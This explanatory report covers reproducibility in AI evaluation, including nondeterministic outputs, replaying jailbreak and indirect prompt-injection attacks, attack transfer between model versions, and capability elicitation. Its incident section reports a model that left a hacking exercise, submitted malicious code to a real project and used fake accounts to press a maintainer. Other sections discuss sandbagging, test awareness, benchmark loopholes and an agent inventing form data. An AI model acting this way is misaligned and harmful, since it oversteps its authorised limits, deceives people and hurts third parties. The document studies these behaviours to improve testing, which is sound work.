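A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. At temperatures above zero, the server draws one of them with a pseudorandom generator, and a fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable. At temperature zero, it takes the most probable token. A fixed seed or temperature zero gives the same output only if the probabilities are the same each time, though many testers assume that either setting is enough. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the random seed, which controls the sampling, from repeatable probabilities, which depend on the arithmetic and the serving system.

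Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a very large number of these additions for each token.

The order in which the software adds numbers can change because of other users' traffic. A hosted service processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same batch may give the same result every time, but a user can't choose who else sends a request at that moment. In a 2025 analysis summarised in *The Token Not Taken*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on the batch as a main reason hosted models give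 varying answers at temperature zero. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, small numerical differences can also change the route a token takes.

Most of these differences are too small to affect the output. They change it only when two tokens are almost equally probable and the rounding decides which ranks first. The model then continues from a different text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that divergences were rare across thousands of fixed-seed completions from the OpenAI API and were concentrated at a small number of token positions.

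Even rare divergences become likely over a long run. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of diverging, a 256-token answer would stay identical about 97% of the time, but a 50,000-token agent run would stay identical less than 1% of the time.

Providers also change their services in ways that can alter the output of unchanged weights, such as by adopting a new chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a conversation), a lower numerical precision or a new caching method. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with such differences.

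A general model name may be an alias that the provider can point to a newer version without the tester changing anything. Where the provider offers a dated or numbered version, the tester should use and record it. Pinning the version is meant to hold the weights constant, but the serving software may still change.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. A red team could use a similar method to check for changes during a long search, by sending the same harmless prompts before and after it. Since outputs vary even when the model hasn't changed, the team would need to repeat each prompt and compare how often each answer appears.

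### What a local run can fix

A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can hold more factors constant, including the weights, numerical precision, software versions, chat template, random seed and batch size. Processing one request at a time removes the effect of other traffic but is slow. Special software can instead make each result independent of the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches, with some drawbacks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem and describes a design that applies it only to the requests that need it. An outside tester can't use these methods on a hosted model unless the provider offers them.

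The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025) addresses several of these problems for jailbreak research on open-weight models. It saves a run's settings and, for text attacks, the exact sequence of token IDs given to the model at every step, including the system message and template. This record shows changes that a saved prompt would not. For example, some templates insert the current date, so the same prompt produces a different input on another day.

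The toolbox also replaces a standard function that processes prompts of different lengths in one batch. The old function often gave different answers from processing each prompt alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, 256-token outputs matched the single-prompt outputs 71% of the time with the new function and 19% with the old one. In an appendix, outputs from the same model agreed for an average of 53 tokens before diverging, up from 7.5. These figures can't come from the same test, because 71% complete matches would put the average above 180 tokens. Both show a large improvement on that model, but its size is uncertain. The new function did slightly worse on one of the six models tested.

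Some attacks search directly over token IDs and can find sequences that no typed text would produce. These sequences work in the laboratory but can't be replayed through an ordinary chat interface. AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation for this problem, whereas older tools checked only the attack string. In tests on 3,000 runs of the string-search attack GCG, its filter rejected about 2% more candidates and affected 94% of the runs. The toolbox also counts the queries, time and computation used to find an attack separately from those used to sample responses to it. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 published judges and warns users when their settings differ from the originals.

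The same random seeds may give slightly different results on different hardware. Researchers can measure this variation instead of trying to eliminate it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes one such test, which runs a model without random sampling under 12 hardware and software configurations and reports the spread in its accuracy.

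An exactly repeatable run may also be unrepresentative. If users receive randomly sampled answers, a tester who fixes the random seed sees only one of the many answers users might get. Running a fully deterministic set-up ten times with the same seed gives only one observation. To estimate how often an attack works, the tester should use a different seed for each replay and save every seed.

### How selection makes findings fade

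Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 different inputs once each on a model that never changes. Of these, 9,900 are weak and succeed 1% of the time, while 100 are strong and succeed 50% of the time. The attacker keeps every input that succeeds and replays it once. The expected numbers are:

| | Weak inputs | Strong inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Succeed on the first attempt | 99 | 50 | 149 |
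| Succeed again on replay | 1 | 25 | 26 |

Only 26 of the 149 recorded successes, or about 17%, succeed again. Most of the 149 were weak inputs that succeeded by chance the first time, so the drop is an example of regression to the mean. If the developer had released an update between the two rounds, 83% of the recorded attacks would have failed on the new version even if the update had no effect on them. To avoid attributing these failures to the update, the tester has to replay the attacks on the old version as well.

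The success rate mostly stops falling after one replay. Of the 26 inputs that succeeded twice, 25 are strong, so about 48% would succeed a third time. But keeping only those 26 would discard half of the strong inputs that the first round found. If the tester instead replays all 149 inputs three times and keeps those that succeed in at least one replay, about 44 of the 50 strong inputs and 3 of the 99 weak ones should remain.

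Any search that saves its successes selects in this way. This selection may help explain why recorded attacks from a public prompt-injection competition often failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

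### How many replays

Failing to reproduce an attack a few times is weak evidence that it has stopped working. Ten failures in ten independent replays are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 26%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

Mixed results are also imprecise. Three successes in ten replays give a 95% interval for the success rate of about 7% to 65%. The tester should leave the original success out of the count, because it is the reason the input was replayed. If all ten replays fail, including it and reporting "1 in 11" would inflate the estimated success rate.

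### Replays and whole searches

Replaying one input many times measures that input's success rate precisely but does not show what another search would find. Suppose a tester runs five complete searches, takes the best input from each, and replays each of these inputs 100 times. The success rates are 3%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 60%. The 95% interval for the last input is roughly 50% to 69%, but someone who runs the search once more should expect a rate closer to 6%, the median, than to 60%.

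A report that presents the 60% as the attack's typical strength overstates it by a factor of ten. The figure is still useful to defenders, since a real attacker can also run five searches and keep the best input. The report should describe it as the best of five, list the other four results, and give the total resources used by all five searches. The tester should also run the best input again, since part of its lead may be luck.

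The two sources of variation can be written separately. If a tester runs m searches and replays the input from each one r times, the variance of the average success rate is

B/m + W/(m × r),

where B is the variance between the inputs' true success rates and W is the average variance of a single replay. More replays reduce only the second term. For example, suppose the true rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that B = 0.04 and W = 0.20. One search with 100 replays gives an average with a standard error of about 20 points. Twenty searches with five replays each also use 100 replays, but the standard error is about 6 points. The extra searches cost more, and they are the only way to learn how much searches differ.

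Gupta and colleagues measured variation at three levels in Bloom. They first had several judge models score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. They then ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios that nearly always or hardly ever produced the behaviour gave stable scores, while scores for those in between could vary from run to run. This is expected for a simple success or failure, because the variance p(1 − p) is highest when the probability of success, p, is 50%.

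Finally, they generated whole sets of scenarios three times from the same configuration. The share of conversations that showed the behaviour strongly (a score of at least 7 out of 10) generally varied little between sets. An average over 100 conversations can be stable even when many of the individual conversations are not, so a particular transcript may not recur.

### Rerunning the AISI incident

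Testers sometimes can't safely repeat the original event. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills on a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 left the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge. Nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

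In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced a follow-up study of the most severe run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes restarting that run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers used one of these summaries as the starting point. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainers were not among the authorised targets. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns.

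The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, for 225 runs per model. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. That result puts the underlying rate above about 89% at 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 31%. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in its 225 runs.

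Mythos 5's 100% is compatible with the earlier 21% because the two rates measure different things. The 21% estimates how often a fresh run of the challenge leads to some unsanctioned action. The reruns began after the model had already chosen its target, opened an account and posted a malicious message, so they estimate how often it continues from that point. Because the reruns all share one history, they measure variation between replays of a single event, and even 225 clean runs by Opus 5.5 don't establish how it would behave from another starting point.

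Järviniemi and colleagues used a second test with 100 simulated hacking challenges, each generated from its own Petri seed. Every challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They ran each challenge two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Target | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
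| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behaviour was therefore not limited to one transcript or one model. The zeros are less precise than they would be if every run were independent. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. The rule of three would put its rate below 1% if all 300 were independent. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of such scenarios in which at least one of three runs would include an attempt.

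Some differences between models may have causes other than willingness to attack. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in a longer test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and might act differently on a real network. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be being tested. Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or recognise the test. Running the same scenarios more times would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't separate these explanations.

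## Capability elicitation and the conditions behind a score

More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they can't correct a poor set-up. A capability elicitation score is therefore still a lower bound on what the model can do under the conditions of the test. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a score that is still rising when the token limit ends the test does not show the model's ceiling.

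Safety decisions often need an upper bound on what a model can do. A developer might release a model on the grounds that it can't carry out a certain cyberattack, but a low score supports that claim only with further argument. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out much of that argument.

### From a failed test to a missing ability

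Concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed a set of tests depends on several assumptions. One is that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous task, which evaluators usually can't run. Failure is strong evidence of inability if the test task is an easier part of the dangerous task, since a model that can do the whole task can do the part, but it shows little if the test task is harder or only loosely related.

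Inferring inability from a low score also assumes that the model had what it needed. A vague prompt, a missing tool or a small token budget can make a capable model fail. Testers can improve the set-up until further work stops raising the score. Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They also report the changes that made no difference, so that anyone assessing a claim of inability can see what was tried.

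METR (2024), a research non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, recommends making these improvements on a separate development set of tasks. If testers adjust their prompts on the test tasks themselves, they may add hints that help only on those tasks, and the score will then overstate how well the model does on new ones.

A score can also understate a model's capability if the model refuses a task or deliberately underperforms. Open refusal is easy to see in a transcript, and a tester can often avoid it by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply even with harmful requests. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because it can look like a lack of ability. Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, with training that rewards good performance. If the model underperforms on the training tasks too,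 this training should correct the behavior.

This remedy has gaps. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, which include colluding with another AI. A model that holds back only on collusion won't do so during training, so training won't correct it. Training on human demonstrations can also teach a model to work like a person when another method would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. According to the essay, the models of its time could not yet sandbag selectively, but evaluators have to reconsider that judgement for every new model.

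Finally, the testers must be at least as skilled and well equipped as the people the claim covers. Redwood Research argues that 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists, but not for the whole open-source community, whose methods keep improving. A companion report by METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for gains that the developer, or someone who has stolen the model's weights, makes after the evaluation.

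If all these premises hold, the evaluator can claim that certain users with certain resources are unlikely to elicit the ability from the model. METR reached a limited conclusion of this kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor on automated AI research and rogue replication, partly because the model's 50% time horizon was in line with earlier trends. This horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimated it at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Such a range normally reflects chance and the selection of tasks, so it doesn't account for what a better scaffold or a larger budget might achieve.

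### Token and cost limits

A larger token budget can make a model's time horizon several times longer. On AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model's 80% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

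These budgets are inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum below $60. About 8% of the tasks had no successful attempt until AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

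The effect of a larger budget varies by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. They let each model submit answers repeatedly and replaced old parts of its history with summaries so it could continue past its context window. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit from the usual published value (or the top of the range, where there is one) to theirs.

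| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

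The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means that a typical model solved one or two more. Tokens also matter on the two software benchmarks, but the gains there were small because most of the benefit came before the highest published limit. Published limits for TerminalBench start at about 930,000 tokens, and AISI reports a rise of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual limit.

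Researchers disagree about whether performance stops rising as the budget grows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau in every period of model releases it examines. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds no plateau within the budgets it tested, and a roughly constant gain each time the budget grows by the same factor. Both patterns involve diminishing returns, because if each doubling of the budget brings the same gain, each gain requires twice as much additional budget as the last. The useful evidence for a claim that a model can't do certain tasks is that model's performance curve on those tasks, measured well past the point where it flattens.

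A tester can draw much of this curve from one set of long runs by counting every run that was unfinished at a lower limit as a failure at that limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method because it compares each run with itself, which removes chance differences between runs. Success on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, rose with spending, while on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, additional budget and tool use did not meaningfully improve results. The method assumes that an agent would work the same way under a tighter limit. An agent that knows its limit may hurry or choose a simpler plan, so the curve can understate what it would achieve with a small budget.

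AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a budget by looking for the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts, each at a different task, cost an average of $2, $8 or $35 per attempt under three budget limits, and produce 2, 30 or 32 successes. The costs per success are $100, about $27 and about $109. The middle limit has the lowest cost per success, but it would miss two tasks that the model can do, which matters most if the report is going to claim that the model can't do them.

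### Scaffolds, prompts and tools

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The simplest, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a complete plan before it starts. Five models answered each question three times with each scaffold.

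On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold. When Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, the difference grew to 28 points, because the defect had mostly harmed the two better scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

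The 28 points do not only reflect how the scaffold organises the work, because ReAct also had different tools. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, but Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on the easier questions differed clearly between them. That difference must come from the prompts and the order of work, whose effects the experiment did not separate.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a case where the scaffold made little difference. METR had measured Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with its own general-purpose scaffolds, and sceptics suspected that the companies' specialised coding products would do much better. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32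 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

METR looked for technical faults mainly on tasks where the specialised scaffolds did much worse than its own, and rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. These checks favoured the specialised scaffolds, which makes their failure to outperform METR's more convincing. METR's finding doesn't conflict with Starace's, because the models and tasks were different. An evaluator can't assume that a scaffold effect measured on one model will be the same size on another.

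### Attempts, feedback and refusals

Researchers also combine attempts into a score in different ways. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A table that records only whether a model has ever completed the attack would correctly mark both as successful. The success rates of 60% and 30% give more information but don't establish a ranking, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (26% to 88% and 7% to 65%). *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, warns against putting the best of several attempts on the same axis as a single attempt with a fixed budget.

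Feedback between attempts can matter more than the number of attempts. In some runs, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. In both cases, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which submission is right, so these scores overstate what that user would get. The feedback is more realistic for hacking, because attackers can often see whether an attack has worked.

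Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. For example, GPT-Red outperformed an ordinary GPT-5.5 on data-theft tasks. The AI Security Institute cites research in which improvements made after training were worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Safeguards lower a score without removing the underlying ability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and completes 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The 50% is a fair estimate for all 100 tasks only if the refused tasks are no harder than the rest. Running all 100 tasks on a helpful-only version of the model avoids that assumption. The 30% is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user could get, while the helpful-only score is closer to what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a reliable jailbreak.

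### How often papers state their conditions

Most published papers leave out the conditions needed to interpret their capability claims. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 paper records, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 18,574 papers that tested a named language model, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details from every abstract and from the 4,766 papers whose full text it could read.

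| Condition | Share of full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that offer it | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools, for models that support them | 5.6% |
| All the set-up details that apply | 1.2% |

Few papers described a scaffold. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers in the last comparison gave all the set-up details that applied. The share of papers giving every detail rose only from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Medical papers gave the test date more often than coding papers (28% against 5%).

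These omissions matter because about 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A study might test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and conclude that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell that the finding concerns a small, older model in a basic setup.

The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and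 a model scored on the index, the median was 3.52. This is strong evidence that papers test outdated models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better set-up. They illustrate how omissions might compound with an example on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, where nine downgrades take a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from results on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model, so the example can't show how much any one omission lowers the score.

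### Open-world evaluations and CRUX #1

Benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade and that testers can afford to run many times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing them with a few long, realistic tasks, often involving live services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

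In Kapoor and colleagues' first case, CRUX #1, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold and had its own virtual computer and accounts. They were mainly interested in how it handled the paperwork, such as signing certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. They did two trial runs first, and told the agent that it was being evaluated. Knowing this might make a model behave better, but a model can't fake the ability to publish an app.

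The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions. The other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. With this help, the agent could do nearly all of the work. Kapoor and colleagues list the interventions so that readers can judge the result.

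The run cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on building and submitting the app and $975 on checking whether Apple had replied. The checks cost $35 an hour until the agent, by itself, found a way to do them for $3 an hour. A $100 limit could have ended the run about two hours into the wait, and an automated grader might then have recorded a failure even though the agent had finished its part.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting results by cost, for example as a success rate per dollar, so readers can judge whether more money would have helped. The $25 figure is relevant to an app store worried about spam, but it excludes about eight hours of human work and $50 of computing to prepare the environment. Someone submitting many apps could spread both across all of them.

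One run can't show how often the agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues don't use single runs to rank models. They accept that others may be unable to reproduce a run exactly. They also recommend defining the ability under test, documenting interventions, publishing logs, monitoring the agent as it works and doing trial runs first. With the logs, outsiders can at least check the analysis.

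### False successes

A score is a valid lower bound only if its successes are genuine. A false success occurs when the grader passes a run in which the model did not do the intended task. In the software benchmark SWE-bench, agents could find the official fix in a project's stored history. NIST points out that outsiders were able to measure this loophole's effect on the leaderboard because the benchmark's maintainers had published the agents' logs.

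Even a solution that doesn't cheat can pass because the test is too easy. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Those runs are evidence that a model can pass the tests, but not that maintainers would accept its changes. In CRUX #1, Apple approved an agent's app even though its sound switch did nothing. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they read the logs.

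Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as count passes. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and a person reads a random 30 of the 60 passing transcripts and finds that the model exploited a loophole in 6 of them. The best estimate of the true score is then 48%. The 95% interval for the share of false successes is about 8% to 39%, which leaves between 37 and 55 genuine successes. Finding no loopholes in a small sample is only weak evidence that there are none, just as a short run of failed attacks is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

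In the METR scaffold study, a language model scanned every run for cheating and a person reviewed the ones it flagged. This covers more runs than reading a sample, but the person never sees the cases the scanner misses. Reviewers could estimate how common those cases are by also reading a random sample of unflagged runs. They also need to sample failed runs, since a faulty grader or a broken tool can hide a genuine success.

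### One model under two limits

MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the model hasn't seen. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one MirrorCode task in 14 hours for $251, and that METR and Epoch AI think the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

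Suppose two evaluators each give the model one attempt at this task, with limits of $10 and $300, and it works as it did in that run. The first evaluator stops it after 4% of the necessary spending and records a failure. The second records a success. Their reports could say:

- "With a limit of $10, Claude Opus 4.7 did not finish rebuilding the program in one attempt; it was still working when we stopped it, so we can't conclude that it lacks the ability."
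- "With a limit of $300, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the program in one attempt, without human help, in 14 hours and for $251; we did not measure how often it would succeed."

Both sentences are true, and the first is useful to someone who wants to know what the model can do on a small budget. The claim "Claude Opus 4.7 cannot rebuild this program" would be false, even though it is consistent with the first evaluator's scores.

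Even a generous time limit can be too low for the largest tasks. For the MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each task three times and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. A run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

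## Why findings against one model version often fail on another

Developers replace their models every few months, and testers then want to know which of their old findings still hold. When testers try saved attacks on a new version, often most of the attacks fail. Some of those would also fail if rerun on the old version, so testers have to find out how many before attributing the other failures to the change in version.

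### Transfer and its baseline

An attack transfers when an input that worked on one model, the source, also works on another. The transfer rate is the share of saved attacks that do so. The right baseline is the replay rate, the share of the same attacks that succeed again on the source. The replay rate is usually well below 100% because attacks are saved only if they succeed, and some succeed by chance.

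Suppose a tester has 100 attacks that each succeeded once on version A. On replay, 60 succeed on A and 15 on B. Reporting that B blocks 85% of known attacks would be misleading, because 40 of them also failed on A when replayed. The success rate on B is a quarter of the rate on A, which is still a large drop.

How low a published transfer rate looks also depends on the baseline. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, LLM-Adaptive had the best average transfer rate, about 43%. That rate is much closer to the attack's average success rate when used directly, about 58%, than to 100%. ReNeLLM had a higher direct rate, 67%, but transferred less well.

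### The indirect prompt injection arena

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a public competition that included a large test of transfer. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. The agents used tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a graphical interface in eight. Participants controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and concealed it from the user in its reply.

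For the transfer test, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran each attack once on the 13 original models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with its thinking mode switched off. Models that can't process images each received 2,449 of the attacks. The table shows the results for seven of the 15 models.

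| Model | Saved attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without thinking | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with thinking | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

The drop from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest comparison between versions. It is not quite fair, because the collection included 344 attacks that participants had found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody in the competition searched for attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 344 had succeeded again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other attacks would have succeeded against it 37% of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro did resist this collection better.

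Rerunning attacks on their source models shows how much of the failure is due to selection. The replay rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, about the same as for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. Compared with that baseline, an attack collection that succeeds half the time on another model may have lost very little effectiveness.

These replays also raise the attack success rate for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% rate amounts to about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks that had succeeded against it during the competition. Attacks found on other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time.

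Each attack ran only once per model, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge can give unreliable results. One run per attack is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of attacks, but not to tell which individual attacks have stopped working.

### Attacks on robust and weak models

In the arena, an attack's success on other models depended heavily on which model it was first found on. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, though with so few attacks, each of these rates is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points in either direction. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. None of the 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

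A transfer rate therefore depends on which models the attacks were found on. Suppose a new model fails on 60% of attacks found on robust models and 5% of those found on weak ones. The transfer rate is 10.5% if a tenth of the collection comes from robust models and 32.5% if half does. Weak models supply more successful attacks, so unless someone balances the collection, it will tend to make a robust new model look very good.

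*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. On average, another model also failed on 82.5% of the tasks where an injection succeeded against GPT-5. For tasks where an injection succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the figure was 39.1%.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. The asymmetry in transfer rates alone is poor evidence for this, because some of it arises simply from more attacks succeeding on the weaker model. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attacks on two models, and 10 beat the robust model, 40 beat the weak one and 8 beat both. Those 8 attacks give a transfer rate of 80% from robust to weak, but only 20% from weak to robust. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 4 attacks would beat both by chance, and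 the rates would still differ, at 40% and 10%.

Better evidence comes from comparing different attacks on the same model. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the whole collection but on at least 44% of the attacks developed against Opus 4.5. Those attacks were clearly stronger, whether because of the weakness they exploited or the skill of their writers. Participants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model to others, which may have raised transfer rates overall.

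### Fit to one model's quirks

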